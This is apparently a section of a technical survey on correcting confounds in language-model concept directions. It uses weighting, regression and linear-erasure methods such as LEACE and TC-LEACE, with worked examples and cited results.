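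*The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, uses "overmatching" for matching on a variable that nearly determines the exposure without being a strong confounder, which reduces statistical power. Overmatching texts leaves few usable pairs. Some other warnings from epidemiology do not apply to texts. *Causal Diagrams* explains that matching cannot remove confounding in case-control studies, which select people by outcome, but can prevent it in cohort studies, which select them by exposure. Choosing texts by their concept label is like selecting people by exposure, so matching can prevent confounding here too.

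Crossed designs often need combinations that rarely occur. In one of Lu's checks, on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, OLMo confidently rejected only 4 correct answers and endorsed 857 wrong ones. For the direction computed from maths, the gap between the two AUROCs was 0.60 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.96).

Texts written to fill a rare cell may be unnatural, like a compensation claim that warmly praises the train. The same can happen when researchers cross a prompt's format with whether it comes from a test, as in the work on evaluation awareness described later. Even if the activations reflect this unnaturalness, comparing such a text with an equally unnatural one that lacks the concept still identifies the concept's effect in unnatural texts, because the model computes their activations as it does for any other text. If the two rare cells, $B$ and $C$, are unnatural in the same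 way and this adds a vector $r$ to both, $r$ cancels in both main effects, just as the interaction does. If only $B$ is unnatural, $r/2$ remains in the correctness contrast and $-r/2$ in the self-judgement contrast.

Results from crossed datasets are less general. Equal weighting gives the rare combinations half the influence, although they may make up a small part of the texts the direction will be used on. In the earlier example of an interaction, the crossed estimate is (1, 0.5), while the effect among the praising texts is (1, 0.9). Selecting examples to fill the cells narrows the population further. For OLMo, only 362 of the 5,549 maths questions passed all of Lu's filters, so the maths results for that model cover only questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and for which it judges both answers confidently.

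## Can weighting correct a corpus that already exists?

Matching discarded 800 of the 1,000 texts in the sentiment corpus. Weighting keeps all of them and corrects the imbalance by counting the rare texts (praise of railways and complaints about restaurants) more heavily than the common ones.

### Inverse-probability weights

The weights come from the propensity score, which researchers also use for matching. For a text with measured confounds $x$, the score is $e(x) = P(T=1 \mid x)$. In the sentiment corpus, topic is the only confound. Of the 500 restaurant texts, 450 are praise, so every restaurant text has a score of 0.9. Every railway text has a score of 0.1.

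*Inverse-probability weighting* weights each text by 1 over the probability of its actual label. A text with the concept gets the weight $1/e(x)$, and a text without it gets $1/(1-e(x))$, where $e(x)$ is the probability that the text has the concept.

| Text | Number | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of a restaurant | 450 | 1.11 | 500 |
| Praise of a railway | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Complaint about a restaurant | 50 | 10 | 500 |
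| Complaint about a railway | 450 | 1.11 | 500 |

Only one railway text in ten is praise, so each one stands in for ten. With $h_i$ for the activation of text $i$, the weighted difference in means is

$$d_w = \frac{\sum_i T_i\,h_i/e(x_i)}{\sum_i T_i/e(x_i)} \;-\; \frac{\sum_i (1-T_i)\,h_i/(1-e(x_i))}{\sum_i (1-T_i)/(1-e(x_i))}.$$

Each text's weight is a single number that multiplies its whole activation, so one propensity model is enough for all 2,304 entries. After weighting, restaurants have half of the total weight in each group. The praising texts average (1, 1) and the complaints average (0, 1), so the difference is (1, 0), which is the effect of praise.

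Im and Cho (2023) explain the general principle in *Active & Passive Causal Inference*. An average over the praising texts weights each topic by its share of those texts, but a causal effect requires weighting each topic by its share of the whole population. Dividing each text's contribution by its propensity score makes this correction. In large samples, the result is correct if the scores are correct and the corpus satisfies overlap and has no unmeasured confounding.

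Weighting can also target the effect among the texts that have the concept. Those texts get a weight of 1 and the others get $e(x)/(1-e(x))$, which is 9 for a complaint about a restaurant and 0.11 for one about a railway. The weight of 9 is equivalent to reusing each restaurant complaint nine times in matching.

With one yes-or-no confound, weighting by the whole corpus gives the same calculation as a crossed design, because each of the four cells gets equal weight. Weighting is more useful when there are many confounds, because a logistic regression can combine topic, length, source and format into one score, while exact matching requires pairs that agree on all of them. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), language models rate texts for attitudes such as concern about safety. The study weighted on 843 properties at once, which reduced the average standardised difference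 between its two groups from 0.18 to 0.06, though 12 properties still differed by more than 0.2.

Researchers in other fields have arrived at nearly the same weights. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) describes a method from algorithmic fairness that weights each example by the frequency of its group times the frequency of its label, divided by how often the two occur together. In the sentiment corpus, this gives weights of 0.56 and 5, exactly half of 1.11 and 10, so the direction is the same. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) deals with classifiers that predict named concepts and then derive a label from them. Its method shuffles the labels to break their association with unwanted concepts, then weights the original data to resemble the shuffled data. This also works for properties with many values, such as length.

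### What the weights cost

Half of the weight in each group now rests on 50 texts, which makes the average less precise. The usual measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted texts that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the praising texts this is 1,000² / 5,556 = 180, so 500 texts carry the information of 180. In a corpus with this symmetrical shape, the effective size is $500(1-D^2)$, where $D$ is the imbalance, and it falls quickly as overlap shrinks:

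| Imbalance $D$ | Rare texts per group | Weight of a rare text | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 2 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 4 | 375 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 180 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 20 | 95 |
| 0.98 | 5 | 100 | 20 |

Adding more texts of the common kind hardly helps. Even an unlimited number of extra texts praising restaurants would raise the effective size of the praising group only from 180 to 200, whereas adding 50 texts praising railways would raise it to 327.

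Large weights also magnify labelling mistakes among the rare texts. Suppose a labeller mislabels 2% of the 450 railway complaints as praise. These nine texts make up 1.8% of the praising group, but 7.6% of its weight after weighting. Labelling errors tend to end up in the rare cells because the common cells next to them contain so many texts that could be mislabelled.

### Trimming extreme weights

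Suppose the corpus also had 200 texts about airlines, only two of which were praise. The propensity score for airline texts is 0.01, so each of the two praising texts gets a weight of 100. Adding the airline texts reduces the effective size of the praising group from 180 to 56, and those two texts account for 78% of the sampling variance.

Researchers often respond by dropping all texts whose score is close to 0 or 1. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* uses the limits 0.05 and 0.95 in its trimmed analyses, which keep 70% of the observations. In the example, these limits remove the airline texts and restore the effective size of 180. They also change the estimand. If praise has the effect (1, 3) in airline texts and (1, 0) elsewhere, the average over the full corpus is (1, 0.5), but the trimmed estimate is (1, 0). This is correct for restaurants and railways, but a researcher who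 reports it should say that it excludes airlines.

Capping the weights keeps every text but removes only part of the confound. With a cap of 5, restaurants have two thirds of the weight among the praising texts and one third among the complaints. The original corpus then gives (1, 0.67) with an effective size of 312. Khan, Schaffernicht and Stork (2025), in *DFW*, propose a smoother alternative, bounded weights that favour the less confounded examples. These weights also shift the population towards texts that could easily have had either label.

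### Regression and doubly robust estimation

Instead of modelling the label, a researcher can model the activations. *Regression adjustment* fits

$$h_i = \alpha + T_i\,\beta + B\,x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

to each entry of the activation, and takes the vector $\beta$ as the direction. All 2,304 regressions have the same predictors, so the computation is cheap. In the sentiment corpus, $\beta$ is (1, 0), with the same precision as the weighted estimate.

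If the effect of praise varies by topic, this regression gives the most weight to topics where praise and complaints are evenly mixed. To estimate the average effect over the whole corpus, the researcher can fit one model $\hat g_1(x)$ to the texts with the concept and another, $\hat g_0(x)$, to the texts without it. Both models then predict an activation for every text, and the estimate is the average of $\hat g_1(x_i) - \hat g_0(x_i)$.

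Regression is unbiased if its model gives the correct mean activation for every combination of concept and confounds. A straight-line model fails in the earlier example with length, where one entry of the activation was 0 for 50-word complaints and 4 for 150-word complaints. The line predicts 2 for complaints of 100 words, the length of all the praising texts, but the true value is 1. The estimated effect is therefore too low by 1, the same bias as in the plain difference in means. Im and Cho suggest that a model may cope with missing combinations if it only has to interpolate between observed ones. The line only interpolates here, but it is still wrong because the relationship is curved and the corpus has no 100-word complaints to show the curve.

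A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two approaches. It starts with the regression estimate and uses the weights to correct the regression's errors:

$$\hat\tau_{DR} = \frac1n\sum_i\left[\hat g_1(x_i)-\hat g_0(x_i) + \frac{T_i\,\big(h_i-\hat g_1(x_i)\big)}{\hat e(x_i)} - \frac{(1-T_i)\,\big(h_i-\hat g_0(x_i)\big)}{1-\hat e(x_i)}\right].$$

This estimator is unbiased if either the propensity model or the activation model is correct, again provided that no confound is missing. Suppose the activation model ignores topic and predicts the group means, (1, 1.8) for praise and (0, 0.2) for complaints. The first part of the formula then gives the confounded difference, (1, 1.6). The predictions are too low for restaurants and too high for railways, and with the correct weights these errors average (0, −0.8) for praise and (0, 0.8) for complaints. Adding the difference between these averages,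 (0, −1.6), gives (1, 0). If instead the activation model is correct but every text wrongly gets a propensity score of 0.5, the errors average zero and the result is again (1, 0). If both models are wrong in these ways, the result is the original (1, 1.6).

The outcome can be a vector, as in *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026), which uses the same kind of correction. For activations, a correct propensity model is more valuable than a correct regression because it protects all 2,304 entries at once, while a regression protects only its own entry.

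Lin and colleagues built such an estimator for the effect of one property of a text on a reader or another external outcome. It requires a summary of the rest of the text, and they compared several ways to produce one. They also measured overlap by the mean squared weight, which is 11.1 in the sentiment corpus and would be 4 if topics were balanced.

Lin and colleagues first tested their method on Amazon reviews with a simulated number of "helpful" votes, so the true effects were known. Ten categories of words determined the votes. They estimated the effect of each category while adjusting for two to nine of the others. Adjusting for more categories brought the estimates closer to the truth, even though the mean squared weight rose.

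The second test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, and took the true effect from a clinical trial. Nearly all the summaries gave an estimate with the correct sign, but every 95% confidence interval included both the true effect and zero. One high-dimensional embedding, MPNet, had far worse overlap than any other summary. Compressing it to 200 dimensions improved the overlap and moved the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval, and compressing a second embedding had the same benefit. The estimator thus works when the relevant properties are known and measured, but the Reddit data were too noisy to show which summary to trust.

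### What the propensity model may see

Giving the propensity model the whole text would avoid missing a confound, but the score would always be 0 or 1 because the text also contains the concept. Gui and Veitch point this out in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022).

This failure can occur without extreme weights. Suppose a model uses the texts in the sentiment corpus to assign a score of 0.99 to all praise and 0.01 to all complaints. Every text then gets a weight of 1.01. The effective sample size is the full 500 per group, and the weighted direction is still (1, 1.6). Only a balance check would reveal that restaurants still have 90% of the weight in one group and 10% in the other. Perfect aliasing has the same result even if the model uses only the topic, because topic then determines the label.

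Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, simulated a related problem in which documents record a hidden confound but some paragraphs also reveal the treatment. The true effect was 5. The estimate was −2.3 without adjusting for the confound and −7.0 with weights based on the full documents. Removing the paragraphs affected by the treatment raised the weighted estimate to 3.5, but also removing the paragraphs about the confound lowered it to −2.9. With the true propensity scores, the estimate was 4.9.

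Removing the passages that reveal the concept is harder for most concepts of interest here. A researcher could delete "wonderful" and "awful" before fitting the propensity model, but praise and complaint also differ in tone throughout the text. Daoud and colleagues acknowledge that a text may not divide neatly in such cases.

Gui and Veitch train a language model to predict each text's outcome with and without the treatment, then estimate the propensity score from these two predictions alone. This discards anything in the text that reveals the treatment but is unrelated to the outcome. They tested the method on Amazon music reviews with a simulated outcome, comparing five-star reviews (the treatment) with one- and two-star reviews. Their estimator was less biased than an outcome model alone in seven of eight settings. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 57–87% of runs,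 while the outcome model's almost never did. Among real complaints to a US financial regulator, polite ones were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a timely reply, but after adjustment, politeness raised the chance by 20 points.

This solution does not carry over well to concept directions. It relies on the outcome being unaffected by much of the information that reveals the treatment. When the outcome is the activation, it depends on almost all of that information, because the model represents the words that reveal the concept. The summary would also need two predictions for each of the activation's 2,304 entries instead of two in total, and a classifier could probably recover the label from those 4,608 numbers.

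That leaves named confounds, such as topic, length, source, format and instruction, which the researcher measures without using the concept. A propensity model given only topic will leave the effect of length in the direction. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about doubly robust training, where adjusting for what a language model's representation contains does not correct for what it omits. The score for each text should also come from a propensity model fitted to other texts. Otherwise a flexible model can memorise the labels and push the scores towards 0 and 1.

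### Weights that serve another purpose

Some steering methods weight texts for reasons unrelated to confounding. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) uses a *weighted mean difference* whose weights are not propensity weights. The method prompts a model to identify the gender a sentence describes, then subtracts the probability of a male answer from the probability of a female one. Sentences with a difference near zero count as neutral, and the rest form two groups. The method subtracts the neutral mean from each activation in these groups and weights the result in proportion to the size of the sentence's probability difference. It then scales the two weighted means to length 1 and subtracts one from the other.

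On six of eight models, positions along this vector correlated more closely with the probability difference than positions along the plain difference in means did. On the other two, the methods were about equal. The largest gap was 0.88 for this vector against 0.69 for the difference in means. Some advantage is expected because the weights come from the same kind of score that the test uses as its target. The vector was also better at removing gender bias from the answers in most models. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), the same researchers use it to audit simulated decisions about credit, college admission and other matters, and argue that the weighting and the neutral sentences help filter out unrelated information.

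Weighting texts by the model's confidence can correct for information unrelated to the model's answer, but a confound is related to it. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 for typical texts, which praise restaurants or complain about railways, and 0.3 for the rare texts that complain about restaurants or praise railways. Weighting by confidence would then raise the topic imbalance in the sentiment corpus from 0.80 to 0.93. Propensity score weighting would reduce the imbalance, because it gives the rare combinations more weight. Like confidence weighting, *Steering by Influence* (2026) favours the texts that most strongly express the concept, which it finds by estimating how much each text contributes to the model's representation of the concept.

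### No direct test on concept directions

No published work appears to apply propensity weights to a language model's concept directions. The case for weighting rests on theory and on results from other fields, where the outcome was usually a single number.

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. One concept it tested was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In the training data, 95% of the singular subjects were in simple sentences and 95% of the plural ones were in sentences with a relative clause, an imbalance of 0.9. At one layer of GPT-2, the difference in means classified 93.3% of new sentences correctly when they had the same imbalance, 50.0% when sentence type was balanced, and 6.0% when the association was reversed. A direction that responded only to sentence type would score 95%, 50% and 5%.

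Karlekar and colleagues also tried GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever sentence type the classifier does worse on. It scored only 13.2% in the reversed test. This result is not evidence against propensity weights, because GroupDRO changes the weight of a whole sentence type, and 95% of the examples within each type still have the same label. Propensity weights would give a weight of 20 to the rare combinations, such as plural subjects in simple sentences.

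Their own method fits a direction shared by both sentence types and a correction for each type. The shared direction scored 84.5% in the reversed test, so the rare examples contained enough information to separate number from sentence type. For harmful requests, where the confound was whether the prompt was direct or disguised, the shared direction scored 81.5% on a small Gemma model, compared with 44.0% for the difference in means. On a Qwen model, it scored at most 51.5%. Weighting would be easy to test on the same data, since both labels are already known for every text.

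## Can the confound be removed from the direction afterwards?

Matching, crossed designs and weighting change which texts enter the averages or how much each text counts. A researcher can also edit the direction after computing it, or edit the activations before averaging them.

### Projecting out the confound

In the sentiment corpus, praise has the effect $a$ = (1, 0), the restaurant topic has the effect $c$ = (0, 2), and the difference in means is $d$ = (1, 1.6). The simplest edit is a projection, which deletes the part of $d$ that lies along some vector $k$:

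$$d' = d - \frac{d\cdot k}{k\cdot k}\,k.$$

If $k$ is the true effect of the topic, (0, 2), the result is (1, 0), which is correct.

But the researcher also has to estimate $k$, and the obvious estimate is another difference in means, restaurant texts minus railway texts. The restaurant texts average (0.9, 2) and the railway texts average (0.1, 0), so the estimate is (0.8, 2). It is also confounded, because the restaurant texts contain more praise. Projecting it out of $d$ leaves about (0.31, −0.12). This removes two thirds of the concept's length and leaves a topic component with the opposite sign, so steering with this vector would push the model slightly away from restaurants.

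The cosine similarity with the effect of praise has still risen, from 0.53 to 0.93, because the topic had a stronger effect than praise. When the confound is weak, the same procedure makes the direction worse. If $c$ were (0, 0.5), the original direction would be (1, 0.4), with a similarity of 0.93. The estimated topic direction would be (0.8, 0.5), and projecting it out would leave (0.10, −0.16), with a similarity of only 0.53.

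Estimating the topic's effect separately within each concept class avoids this. Praise of restaurants minus praise of railways is (0, 2), and the difference is the same for complaints. Projecting out (0, 2) gives (1, 0) again. Both comparisons depend on the 100 texts that go against the trend, so they are impossible under perfect aliasing. In that case, the researcher could estimate the topic's effect from other texts, such as neutral descriptions of restaurants and railways, but would have to assume that the effect is the same in those texts.

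Even with the true confound direction, projection can remove part of the concept's effect if the concept and the confound affect some of the same entries. Suppose praise has the effect (1, 1), so that $d$ is (1, 2.6). Projecting out (0, 2) leaves (1, 0), which removes praise's effect on the second entry. Subtracting the bias itself, $Dc$, is better. The imbalance $D$, counted from the labels, is 0.8, so the result is (1, 2.6) − 0.8 × (0, 2) = (1, 1), the same as with regression adjustment. Projection remains useful when $D$ is unknown, for instance when someone has a finished vector but not the texts behind it.

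### What linear erasure guarantees

Linear erasure edits activations so that no linear predictor can predict a chosen label better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds exactly when the activations have the same mean for every value of the label. To erase topic, an edit must therefore give restaurant texts and railway texts the same mean activation.

Equal means are sufficient to prevent a linear predictor from beating the best constant guess, because the usual loss functions are convex. Convexity makes the predictor's average loss on restaurant texts at least as large as its loss on a single text with their average activation, and the same holds for railway texts. If the two averages are equal, the predictor gives them the same output, and always guessing that output does at least as well as the predictor. Equal means are also necessary, because if they differ, a predictor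 can improve on the best constant guess by giving a little weight to the difference.

Many edits equalise the means, and simple projection is one of them. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the direction that separates the groups, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no label, the three steps reduce to

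$$r(h) = h - \frac{k^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{k^\top \Sigma^{-1}k}\,k,$$

where $k$ is the difference in means for the label being erased, $\mu$ is the mean of all activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Like simple projection, LEACE moves each activation along $k$. It decides how far with the weights $\Sigma^{-1}k$, which take account of how the entries vary together.

A linear edit to the activations changes their difference in means by the same linear map, so its effect on a concept direction is easy to compute. If the sentiment corpus has almost no noise, erasing topic with LEACE turns (1, 1.6) into (0.36, 0), which points exactly along the effect of praise. If praise has the effect (1, 1), the result is (0.36, 0.36), again correct except for its length. LEACE gives these results using the same confounded $k$ = (0.8, 2) that made simple projection give the wrong direction.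 This advantage disappears with noise, as it did for the linear discriminant. With a noise variance of 1 in each entry, LEACE leaves (0.31, −0.12), the same as simple projection to two decimal places.

Erasing one label can damage information about another. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) address this in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* with a method, now called SPLINCE, that erases one label while keeping the covariance between the activations and a second label exactly unchanged. They tested it on Llama models completing sentences about professions, aiming to remove gender stereotypes (plumbers are men) but keep facts (waitresses are women). In Llama 2 7B before erasure, a one-point rise in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59, and a one-point rise in its factual score multiplied them by 15.71. Orthogonal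 projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all reduced the stereotype multiplier to about 0.8. The factual multiplier fell to 5.90 with orthogonal projection and 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLINCE, so SPLINCE preserved the factual association but made it stronger than it was before erasure.

The choice among erasers matters less for trained probes. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained on the edited activations, without a penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions whichever eraser is used, as long as the erasers delete the same direction. They also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, where researchers often compute steering vectors.

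SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the representations and a second label. If that label is the concept, SPLINCE is unsuitable for repairing the concept direction. The covariance is then proportional to the difference in means, so preserving it leaves the direction at (1, 1.6), which still includes the topic.

### Erasing within classes

He and colleagues studied a related privacy problem. A hospital wants to share a model's representations of chest X-rays so that others can diagnose collapsed lungs, but doesn't want to reveal which patients have had a chest tube. Collapsed lungs and chest tubes usually occur together. Global erasure gives images with and without a tube the same mean representation. Within-class erasure does this separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung. He and colleagues prove that if diagnosis and tube are associated, no edit can achieve both kinds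 of erasure and still leave the diagnosis linearly readable.

The proof also works for the sentiment corpus, with sentiment in place of the diagnosis and topic in place of the tube. Suppose a linear score averages $g_1$ for praise and $g_0$ for complaints, whatever the topic. Since 90% of restaurant texts and 10% of railway texts are praise, the average scores of the two topics differ by $0.8\,(g_1 - g_0)$. Global erasure requires this difference to be zero, so $g_1$ must equal $g_0$, and the score doesn't separate praise from complaints. After global erasure, any linear score that does separate them must therefore depend on topic among texts with the same sentiment.

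Their own method, TC-LEACE, keeps the LEACE formula but replaces the overall difference $k$ with the within-class differences, of which there are at most two. The table shows both methods applied to the sentiment corpus with almost no noise.

| Text | Number | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of a restaurant | 450 | (1, 2) | (0.6, 1) | (1, 1.8) |
| Praise of a railway | 50 | (1, 0) | (1.4, 1) | (1, 1.8) |
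| Complaint about a restaurant | 50 | (0, 2) | (−0.4, 1) | (0, 0.2) |
| Complaint about a railway | 450 | (0, 0) | (0.4, 1) | (0, 0.2) |
| Difference in means | | (1, 1.6) | (0.36, 0) | (1, 1.6) |

After LEACE, both topics have the same mean, (0.5, 1), as intended. But in the first entry, which used to respond only to praise, each restaurant text is now 0.8 lower than the railway text with the same sentiment. The two common kinds of text, restaurant praise and railway complaints, used to be 1 apart in that entry and are now only 0.2 apart, so a little noise is enough to mix them up.

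The X-rays show the same pattern. With the image model RAD-DINO, a linear probe for collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.907 on the original representations, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after TC-LEACE. About three quarters of the loss under LEACE came from comparisons between an image with a tube and one without. Collapsed lungs with a tube were easier to detect than those without one before erasure, but harder after LEACE. Someone who knew the diagnosis could still identify tubes with an AUROC of about 0.77 after either method.

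He and colleagues repeated the comparison on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity portraits, using four image models. Among the most strongly associated third of pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss that came from mixed comparisons. It made almost no difference in the middle third and was very slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third. Averaged over all pairs, the improvement was not significant after correction for multiple tests, so within-class erasure is worthwhile mainly when the association is strong.

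Strong associations also leave few examples for estimating the within-class difference. Among X-rays without a collapsed lung, the estimate used only about 100 images with a tube, though the representation has 768 entries. In that group, a linear attacker detected tubes slightly better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608).

They also tested a published method that subtracts the overall mean difference from the representations of images with a tube. A nonlinear attacker who knew the diagnosis then detected tubes with an AUROC 0.066 to 0.142 higher than in the unedited data. The sentiment corpus suggests why. Subtracting (0.8, 2) from every restaurant text turns restaurant praise from (1, 2) into (0.2, 0), so the topic now shows up in the entry for praise. This is the same mistake as projecting out the confounded topic direction.

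The privacy results carry over to concept directions only in part, as the last row of the table shows. TC-LEACE removes every trace of topic within each class but leaves the difference in means at (1, 1.6), because it is designed to keep any association that the class label itself implies. That association is harmless in the hospital's case, since recipients may know the diagnosis and could guess the tube from it, but in a concept direction it is the error to be removed. With a noise variance of 0.04, the direction improves only to (1, 1.38), whose cosine similarity with the effect of praise is 0.59.

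TC-LEACE therefore helps with reading a concept but may not help with steering. If a researcher also applies the edit to new texts, the texts' scores depend on sentiment and no longer on topic. But adding the resulting direction to ordinary activations still pushes them towards restaurants. For steering, the useful part of the method is the within-class estimate of the confound, which the researcher can project out of the direction or, better, subtract from it in proportion to the imbalance.

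### Removing what varies in neutral text

All the methods so far require a label for the confound. Work on emotions offers a remedy when the confound is unknown. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters who feel each emotion, then recorded its activations while it read them. Each vector is the mean activation for one emotion minus the mean over all 171.

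According to Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, the Anthropic researchers found that properties unrelated to emotion could influence how strongly a text activated these vectors. They therefore collected emotionally neutral dialogues and computed the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which neutral text varies most. They took as many components as they needed to explain 50% of the variance, put them in the columns of a matrix $U$, and projected them out of every emotion vector:

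$$\tilde v = v - UU^\top v.$$

When Hollowell repeated this on Google's Gemma 2 27B, it removed 18% of the vectors' variance.

The idea is that topic, length and register vary a lot in neutral text, while emotion hardly varies. In the sentiment corpus, neutral descriptions of restaurants and railways would differ along (0, 2), and projecting out their main component would leave (1, 0). But the projection removes these directions even if they are balanced across the emotion texts. The stories use the same 100 topics for every emotion, so there is no topic imbalance to correct. Any remaining confounds must change with the emotion, such as the pace of the narration. The projection removes those only if neutral dialogues between a person and an AI vary in the same way, and they may not.

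The projection deletes part of the concept if the concept also varies in the neutral texts. This risk is small for terror or grief, but a direction for formality or politeness could lose much of its length, because emotionally neutral text can still range from curt to ceremonious. The texts therefore have to be neutral with respect to the concept in question. Even then, the projection removes any part of the concept's effect that lies along an ordinary direction of variation. If praise has the effect (1, 1), for example, the projection removes the second entry.

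Evidence that the step helps is mixed. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared vectors with and without it in two small Qwen models, using eight emotions and 12,810 neutral texts. The cleaned vectors were better at recognising emotions but not consistently better at predicting whether a text was positive or negative. However, the researchers had chosen the layer by how well the cleaned vectors recognised emotions. The benefit was clearer in steering, where the direction from negative to positive emotions shifted the model's answers more than any of 50 random directions did, but only after cleaning. Khan and colleagues caution that cleaning may also discard information relevant to sentiment.

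Other studies have adopted the step without testing it. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) applies it to vectors computed from nine stories per emotion, using only 40 neutral stories to estimate ordinary variation. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) reports that cleaned vectors ranked the correct emotion 3.9th out of 23 on average, compared with 12th by chance. This shows that the cleaned vectors detect emotions, but without a figure for the uncleaned vectors, we can't tell whether cleaning improved them.

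### Contrasting one concept with many others

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* also works without confound labels, but uses texts about other concepts instead of neutral ones. Let $\mu_t$ be the mean activation for the target concept $t$, and let $\mu_G$ be the average of the means of all the concepts. For each concept $c$, the method computes a scatter matrix, which records how far that concept's texts spread from $\mu_G$ in every direction:

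$$S_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i}(h_{c,i}-\mu_G)(h_{c,i}-\mu_G)^\top.$$

It then looks for a subspace with $k$ dimensions in which the target's texts spread widely and the other concepts' texts do not. If the columns of $W$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, the objective is to maximise

$$\mathrm{tr}(W^\top A_t W), \qquad A_t = S_t - r\,\bar S_{\text{other}},$$

where $\bar S_{\text{other}}$ is the average scatter of the other concepts and $r$ sets how heavily their spread counts against a direction. The solution needs no training. It consists of the $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the largest eigenvalues. The steering vector is the part of $\mu_t - \mu_G$ that lies in this subspace:

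$$v_t = WW^\top(\mu_t-\mu_G).$$

A topic that varies in the texts for every concept has a large spread in the other classes, so the method tends to remove it. In the planted-topic experiment, the projection lowered the vector's cosine similarity with the topic from 0.849 to 0.071. It also raised the steering score to 0.543, recovering most of the loss without using topic labels.

The method has its own version of the overlap condition. Suppose a topic occurs in 90% of the target's texts and 20% of the texts for each of many other concepts. Its spread around $\mu_G$ is then 3.6 times as large in the target's texts, so the topic counts as part of the concept unless $r$ is above 3.6. If the topic occurs in only 1% of the other texts, $r$ has to be above 89. If it never occurs in them, the method can't distinguish it from the concept.

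The opposite error happens when the other concepts are related to the target. If the target is surprise and the others include fear and excitement, any arousal they share with surprise varies widely within the other classes, so the correction reduces it in the surprise direction too. In one test on the AxBench benchmark, scores rose with up to 20 other concepts but fell with 50. The researchers suggest that noise or correlated concepts caused the drop.

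The method outperformed six other ways of steering through activations on all four benchmarks, in each of three models. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B:

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Difference in means | Contrastive covariance | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench concepts (0 to 2) | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Personality traits (0 to 100) | 60.7 | 77.2 | 82.4 | 70.4 |
| Emotions (0 to 100) | 23.2 | 78.9 | 89.4 | 76.7 |
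| Truthful and informative answers (0 to 100) | 79.5 | 84.8 | 92.2 | 71.9 |

The researchers tuned $k$ and $r$ for each concept, but with $k$ = 32 and $r$ = 1 throughout, the method still won 10 of the 12 comparisons with the other activation methods. In conversations of 20 turns, the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept fell from 93% to 80% with the method, and from 36% to 10% with the difference in means. In a study with 23 human raters, the method's average AxBench score was 1.01, compared with 0.50 for the next-best activation method.

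These gains may not all come from removing confounds. Restricting a vector to 32 dimensions also removes sampling noise. Part of the improvement comes from comparing the target concept with the average over all concepts instead of with a single negative group. With that baseline already in place, adding the projection raised the AxBench score by only 0.17 to 0.19 points. The baseline may also remove a confound, because AxBench's positive and negative texts differ in authorship, and comparing concepts with each other largely cancels that difference.

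### Making concept vectors perpendicular

If a researcher has labels for many concepts, another option is to compute all their vectors together and penalise any similarity between them. Erogullari and colleagues do this for the 40 attributes in the celebrity portraits. With one vector of length 1 in each row of a matrix $V$, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\|VV^\top - I\|^2,$$

which is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. They add it to the loss that defines the ordinary vectors, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

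The vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular, and on average they separated images with and without an attribute nearly as well as before. Separation improved most for "pale skin" and declined most for "young". When $\lambda$ was too large, separation collapsed, because random perpendicular vectors satisfy the penalty equally well. In edited portraits, the new "necktie" vector added a tie without the moustache that had come with the old one.

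Erogullari and colleagues ran a second test to measure side effects. They stamped a date on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network learned to use the date as a sign of blond hair. They also put a white box on half of the dated pictures and 10% of the undated ones. Subtracting the ordinary date vector from the activations made the network slightly more accurate when every picture had a date, but much less accurate on clean pictures. When they subtracted the perpendicular vector instead, the network did well on both dated and clean pictures.

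Date stamps and white boxes are unrelated, so perpendicular vectors are a reasonable goal for them. But many concepts are related. Smiling raises the cheeks, so a vector for smiling that is perpendicular to the one for high cheekbones leaves out part of what smiling does. If the true effects of two concepts are 45 degrees apart, no pair of perpendicular vectors can match both.

Emotions are a clear case of concepts whose directions overlap because their meanings do. Anthropic found that similar emotions have similar vectors, and Hollowell found the same broad structure in Gemma. The main component of Gemma's emotion vectors accounts for 26.7% of their variance and correlates at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Topic imbalance can't explain this, because each emotion has the same number of stories on each topic. Forcing the vectors for fear and panic to be perpendicular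 would delete much of what both words mean.

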